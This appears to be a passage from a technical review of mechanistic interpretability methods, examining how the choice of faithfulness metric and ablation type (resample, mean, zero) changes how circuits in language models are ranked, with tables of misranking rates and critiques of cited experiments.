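Even with resampled activations, probability difference misranks 53% of pairs on the documentation task, compared with about 6% for each of the other two metrics. The reference circuit agrees with the model on only 34% of held-out answers on this task. A circuit that gives 30% of its probability to the right variable name and 50% to wrong ones scores −0.2, while a circuit so damaged that it hardly predicts any of the names scores about 0, which counts as better. This may explain the high misranking rate, and it resembles the earlier case in which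 flattening the output looked like recovery.

The amount of editing doesn't predict ranking errors well. Geng and colleagues compared edited circuits with the reference by KL under zero ablation. On the year task, this comparison misranked 26 of 30 cases with half of the circuit replaced. On the documentation task, it misranked 23 of 30 cases after a single swap and none with three quarters replaced.

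### Circuits that search algorithms found

Random edits may produce circuits that no researcher would ever consider. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the outputs of four search algorithms: ACDC, attribution patching on connections, its version with integrated gradients, and Edge-SP, which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. They ran each algorithm 30 times per task, extracted circuits of the reference circuit's size, and compared circuits from the same algorithm. The rates for the four pretrained-model tasks are:

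| Metric | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Logit difference | 16.4% | 27.0% | 38.2% |
| Probability difference | 17.6% | 30.4% | 39.9% |

The three metrics look interchangeable here, and the ablation seems to account for nearly all of the variation. But averaging over tasks hides large disagreements. In the appendix, Geng and colleagues also compare Wang and colleagues' hand-built indirect-object circuit with each of the 120 circuits that the algorithms found. Added up over the four algorithms, the misrankings are:

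| Metric | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 23 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Logit difference | 4 of 120 | 4 of 120 | 113 of 120 |

With mean ablation, logit difference almost always ranks the hand-built circuit correctly and KL usually doesn't. Zero ablation reverses this. In the year task, the more accurate metric for the 30 ACDC circuits also depends on the ablation. Under resample or mean ablation, KL misranks none of them against the reference and logit difference misranks all 30. Under zero ablation, KL misranks all 30 and logit difference misranks none.

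These counts look more decisive than they are, because every comparison in a row of the table involves the same hand-built circuit. If zero ablation gives that circuit a very low logit difference, the circuit loses nearly all 120 comparisons. The table is still good evidence that the choices of metric and ablation interact, since a correction for either one alone couldn't produce this pattern.

### When all three metrics agree

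Requiring several metrics to agree does not always prevent a wrong ranking of circuits. For the circuits discovered in the pretrained models, with the three ablations pooled, Geng and colleagues found that all three metrics gave the worse circuit the higher score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). In 144 of those cases, the worse circuit's held-out agreement was at least 5 percentage points lower than the better circuit's.

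Rankings are still more reliable when all three metrics agree than when KL is used alone. When the three agreed on how to rank two circuits that differ in held-out behaviour, they were right in 5,220 comparisons, or about 79% of the time. KL alone was right about 66% of the time. For edited circuits, the figures are 93% and 81%.

The remaining errors aren't surprising. All three scores come from the same ablated run, so if the inserted activations make a good circuit malfunction, the malfunction affects all three.

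### Is held-out agreement the right judge?

All these rates assume that held-out agreement identifies the better circuit. There are several reasons to doubt that it always does.

Most importantly, the held-out test itself uses resample ablation. Computing a KL score under resample ablation therefore involves running the circuit almost as the test does, only on different prompts, while scoring under zero ablation involves running it in different conditions. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on the year task shows that the two ablations rank those circuits very differently, but it doesn't show that the ranking under zero ablation is wrong. If the held-out test had used zero ablation, the scores under zero ablation might well have looked best. Comparisons between metrics under one ablation are fairer because each metric then has the same advantage or handicap.

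This objection doesn't apply to the misrankings under resample ablation, but many of those are near-ties. On most of the pretrained-model tasks, the held-out test has 100 prompts with three donors each, so one answer changes agreement by 0.33 percentage points. Among the discovered circuits that KL misranked under resample ablation, the median gap was 0.67 points, or about two answers in 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of 5 points or more. A different sample of prompts could reverse many of the smaller gaps, so the 18.0% figure probably overstates how often KL favors a circuit that is really worse. Zero ablation caused more serious errors. For edited circuits on the same four tasks, 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs that KL misranked under zero ablation had a gap of at least 5 points.

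Held-out agreement is also a step metric, and it can rank circuits differently from KL even when the ablation does no harm. Suppose the model always gives Mary 90% and John 10%. Circuit A gives Mary 55% on every prompt. Circuit B matches the model exactly on nine prompts out of ten and gives Mary 45% on the tenth. A agrees with the model's top answer on every prompt and B on 90% of them, but A's average KL divergence is 0.29 and B's is 0.05. This would count as a 10-point misranking by KL, although B reproduces the model's output much better than A on nine prompts out of ten.

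A circuit can also give the right answers without containing the mechanism that the model uses. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their result as a failure to rank circuits by behaviour. This distinction affects the InterpBench results. On three of the ten tasks, the 85 circuits found with integrated gradients all had 100% held-out agreement, while the known mechanism had between 97.8% and 99.4%. KL under zero ablation scored the known mechanism higher in all 85 comparisons, which count as misrankings because the known mechanism had lower agreement.

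The known mechanism may not be the best circuit in those comparisons. To reproduce how the benchmark runs it, Geng and colleagues had to add every outgoing connection of its components, which expanded it from 14 connections to 177 on one task. A discovered circuit of 177 connections could contain the original 14 and a better selection of the other 163. But a score that ranks the known mechanism first isn't necessarily mistaken.

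### Putting the model's own activations back

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, in which an ablation outside the circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. One circuit may perform better than another with these altered inputs and so get a higher score.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that KL had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in agreement of at least 0.5 points. In 53 pairs, both circuits came from a search algorithm, and in the other 47, one was the reference circuit. Half of the pairs came from resample ablation and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. For each pair, they picked some of the ablated connections at random and restored their activations from the full model's run on the same prompt. If the better circuit now had the higher score on the scoring prompts, they checked the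 same connections on the held-out prompts.

This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resample ablation. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and restored between 5% and 80% of the groups. At 5%, they still reversed the ranking in 60 cases, typically by restoring one group of about 17 connections.

The experiment shows that these rankings are fragile. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original errors, because the search had many chances to succeed, with ten random selections at each of five levels. If each selection had an even chance of reversing the ranking for any reason, ten attempts would produce at least one reversal 99.9% of the time. The check on held-out prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but it doesn't show that restored activations tend to help the better circuit.

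Restoring most of the connections also brings both circuits close to the full model, so their scores differ very little and a few remaining replacements can determine which one scores higher. The small restorations avoid this problem, but the search for them was usually within larger selections that had already worked.

Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that KL had ranked correctly. If the search turned almost as many of those into misrankings, the 96 reversals would be weak evidence about which circuit the ablation had put at an unfair disadvantage.

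### Repeating a result with another ablation

Few researchers compute nine scores for every result. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same one, which makes it hard to tell whether the studies' results would hold under a different ablation. Some recent studies check their main result with a second ablation, which takes less work than computing all nine scores.

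Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and zero-ablated them. For circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs found with integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific but varied far more between examples of the same task.

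Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions held. Their design makes this likely, since both sides of each comparison use the same ablation and the same metric. If zero ablation is generally more damaging than mean ablation, it should be more damaging both to a task's own circuit and to another task's circuit. However, they measured accuracy throughout, so they did not test whether their conclusions depend on the metric.

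Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) had a more mixed result in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, where they looked for the attention heads that two Llama models use to classify sentiment in low-resource languages. They ablated all the other heads to see how much accuracy remained, and separately ablated only the chosen heads, the circuit, to see how much accuracy was lost. The table compares the circuit in the 3-billion-parameter model with an equal number of heads whose relevance scores were near zero, with results averaged over five languages.

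| Heads | Accuracy kept, mean ablation | Accuracy kept, zero ablation | Accuracy lost, mean ablation | Accuracy lost, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Scores near zero | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Under either ablation, the model loses more accuracy without the circuit's heads than without the others. The circuit also does better than the other heads when each set runs alone, except under zero ablation, where the supposedly irrelevant heads do slightly better. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that redundant heads or the removal of interfering heads could explain this, and they treat the accuracy lost when heads are removed as the more informative measure.

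That seems reasonable, since running the circuit alone means ablating over 90% of the heads, which gives the replacement values much more influence. Nur'aini and colleagues had also pruned the circuit to do well on both tests under mean ablation, which favored the mean-ablation results. The zero-ablation results are therefore a more independent check on the circuit, even though zeros are the harsher replacement.

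Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama also varied the metric in an earlier study, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in three language models and an image model, and measured both accuracy and loss. With half of the neurons ablated, replacing their activations with ones resampled from random inputs did more damage than replacing them with zeros or means, in every model and on both metrics.

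With 90% ablated, the metrics disagreed about RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words:

| Replacement | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.2% | 12.99 |
| Mean | 10.5% | 13.31 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 7.6% | 11.32 |

Resampling did the least damage when measured by loss and the most when measured by accuracy. All three losses are above 10.8, roughly what uniform guessing over RoBERTa's vocabulary would give, so the ablated model was confidently wrong much of the time. Loss then depends largely on how confident the wrong answers are, which doesn't affect accuracy. For a model this badly damaged, neither ranking is strong evidence about which replacement is best, and the agreement at 50% is more useful.

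### When both ablations are right

Two ablations can give different results for the same circuit and both be correct. In the compiled model described earlier, for example, the connection that the model uses only for token positions is necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under resample ablation.

Miller and colleagues used this model to explain an apparent failure of circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on it and counted the position-carrying connection as part of the true circuit. All three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it, so none of them could detect the connection, and they seemed to miss part of the mechanism. Miller and colleagues stopped counting that connection as part of the true circuit. They also adapted the two algorithms that had ablated whole components to work on connections, as ACDC already did. All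 three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same thing could explain part of the 53.4% on the year task. The prompts there share a template, so their activations carry much of the same information, such as positions and the fact that a year should come next. Resampling the components outside a circuit keeps this shared information available to the circuit, while zeroing them removes it. A circuit that compares years well but relies on the rest of the model for the shared information would do well under resampling and badly under zero ablation.

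Miller and colleagues advise choosing the ablation to suit the research question. For the indirect-object circuit, zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name next, and mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit only has to pick the right name. On this view, a circuit has no single correct score until the researcher specifies which parts of the task it must perform.

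This doesn't explain every disagreement in the tables, though. KL and logit difference had misranking rates of 19.5% and 78.7% on the same indirect-object circuits, both under zero ablation, so the question about shared information was the same. That gap must come from how the two metrics respond to the outputs that zero ablation produces.

### Is mean ablation a cheap stand-in for resampling?

Means and resampled activations both preserve what is constant across prompts and remove what varies, so it's less clear why a researcher would need both. Some researchers regard mean ablation as a cheap approximation. On their account, the quantity of interest is the model's typical output when the ablated component carries an activation from a random prompt. If f(x, a) is the output on prompt x with activation a inserted, that is

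E[f(x, a)]

averaged over many donor prompts. Computing it takes a separate run for every donor. Mean ablation needs only one run, because it averages the activations first and computes

f(x, E[a])

The two are equal if f is linear in a, but can differ a lot otherwise. Resampling from a single donor is also an approximation, since it uses one random draw instead of the average.

Other researchers think mean ablation has its own purpose, because a resampled activation pushes the model's output towards the donor's answer, while a mean leaves it closer to neutral. Saving compute can't be the reason to prefer means, since inserting a single resampled activation takes no more compute than inserting a mean.

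An experiment by Miller and colleagues shows this push. The task is to predict whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated all of Pythia-2.8B, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell to 0% when they instead inserted activations from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, so the inserted activations always supported a wrong answer.

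But the 0% depends on how they paired the prompts, and that pairing makes this counterfactual ablation in the terms used here. If they had drawn donors evenly from all three sports, about a third would have supported the right answer, and accuracy should have been close to 33% again.

Whether the two ablations then count as equivalent depends on the metric. Suppose mean ablation gives each of three sports a probability of one third, while resampling gives the donor's sport 98% and the others 1% each. Accuracy is about 33% either way. The loss is 1.10 under mean ablation but averages 3.08 under resampling, because two thirds of the donors make the model confidently wrong. Averaging the output probabilities over the donors before computing the loss gives 1.10 again. The "typical output" that mean ablation is meant to approximate is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether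 to average the probabilities or the metric scores.

Results from real circuits suggest that means and resampled activations aren't interchangeable. If means simply approximated resampled activations, both should rank circuits in roughly the same order. In the comparison with the hand-built indirect-object circuit, logit difference produced 4 misrankings out of 120 under both ablations, but KL produced 23 under resample ablation and 96 under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues also found that the published circuit for the documentation task did much better under mean ablation than under resampling when they ablated individual connections.

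A mean may be a vector that the component never produces, and it can affect later components in unexpected ways. Using several donors reduces the bias from any single one without inserting such a vector, but it requires more runs. Geng and colleagues used three donors per prompt, which is enough to average out some of the bias towards particular wrong answers, but not to show how much of it remains.
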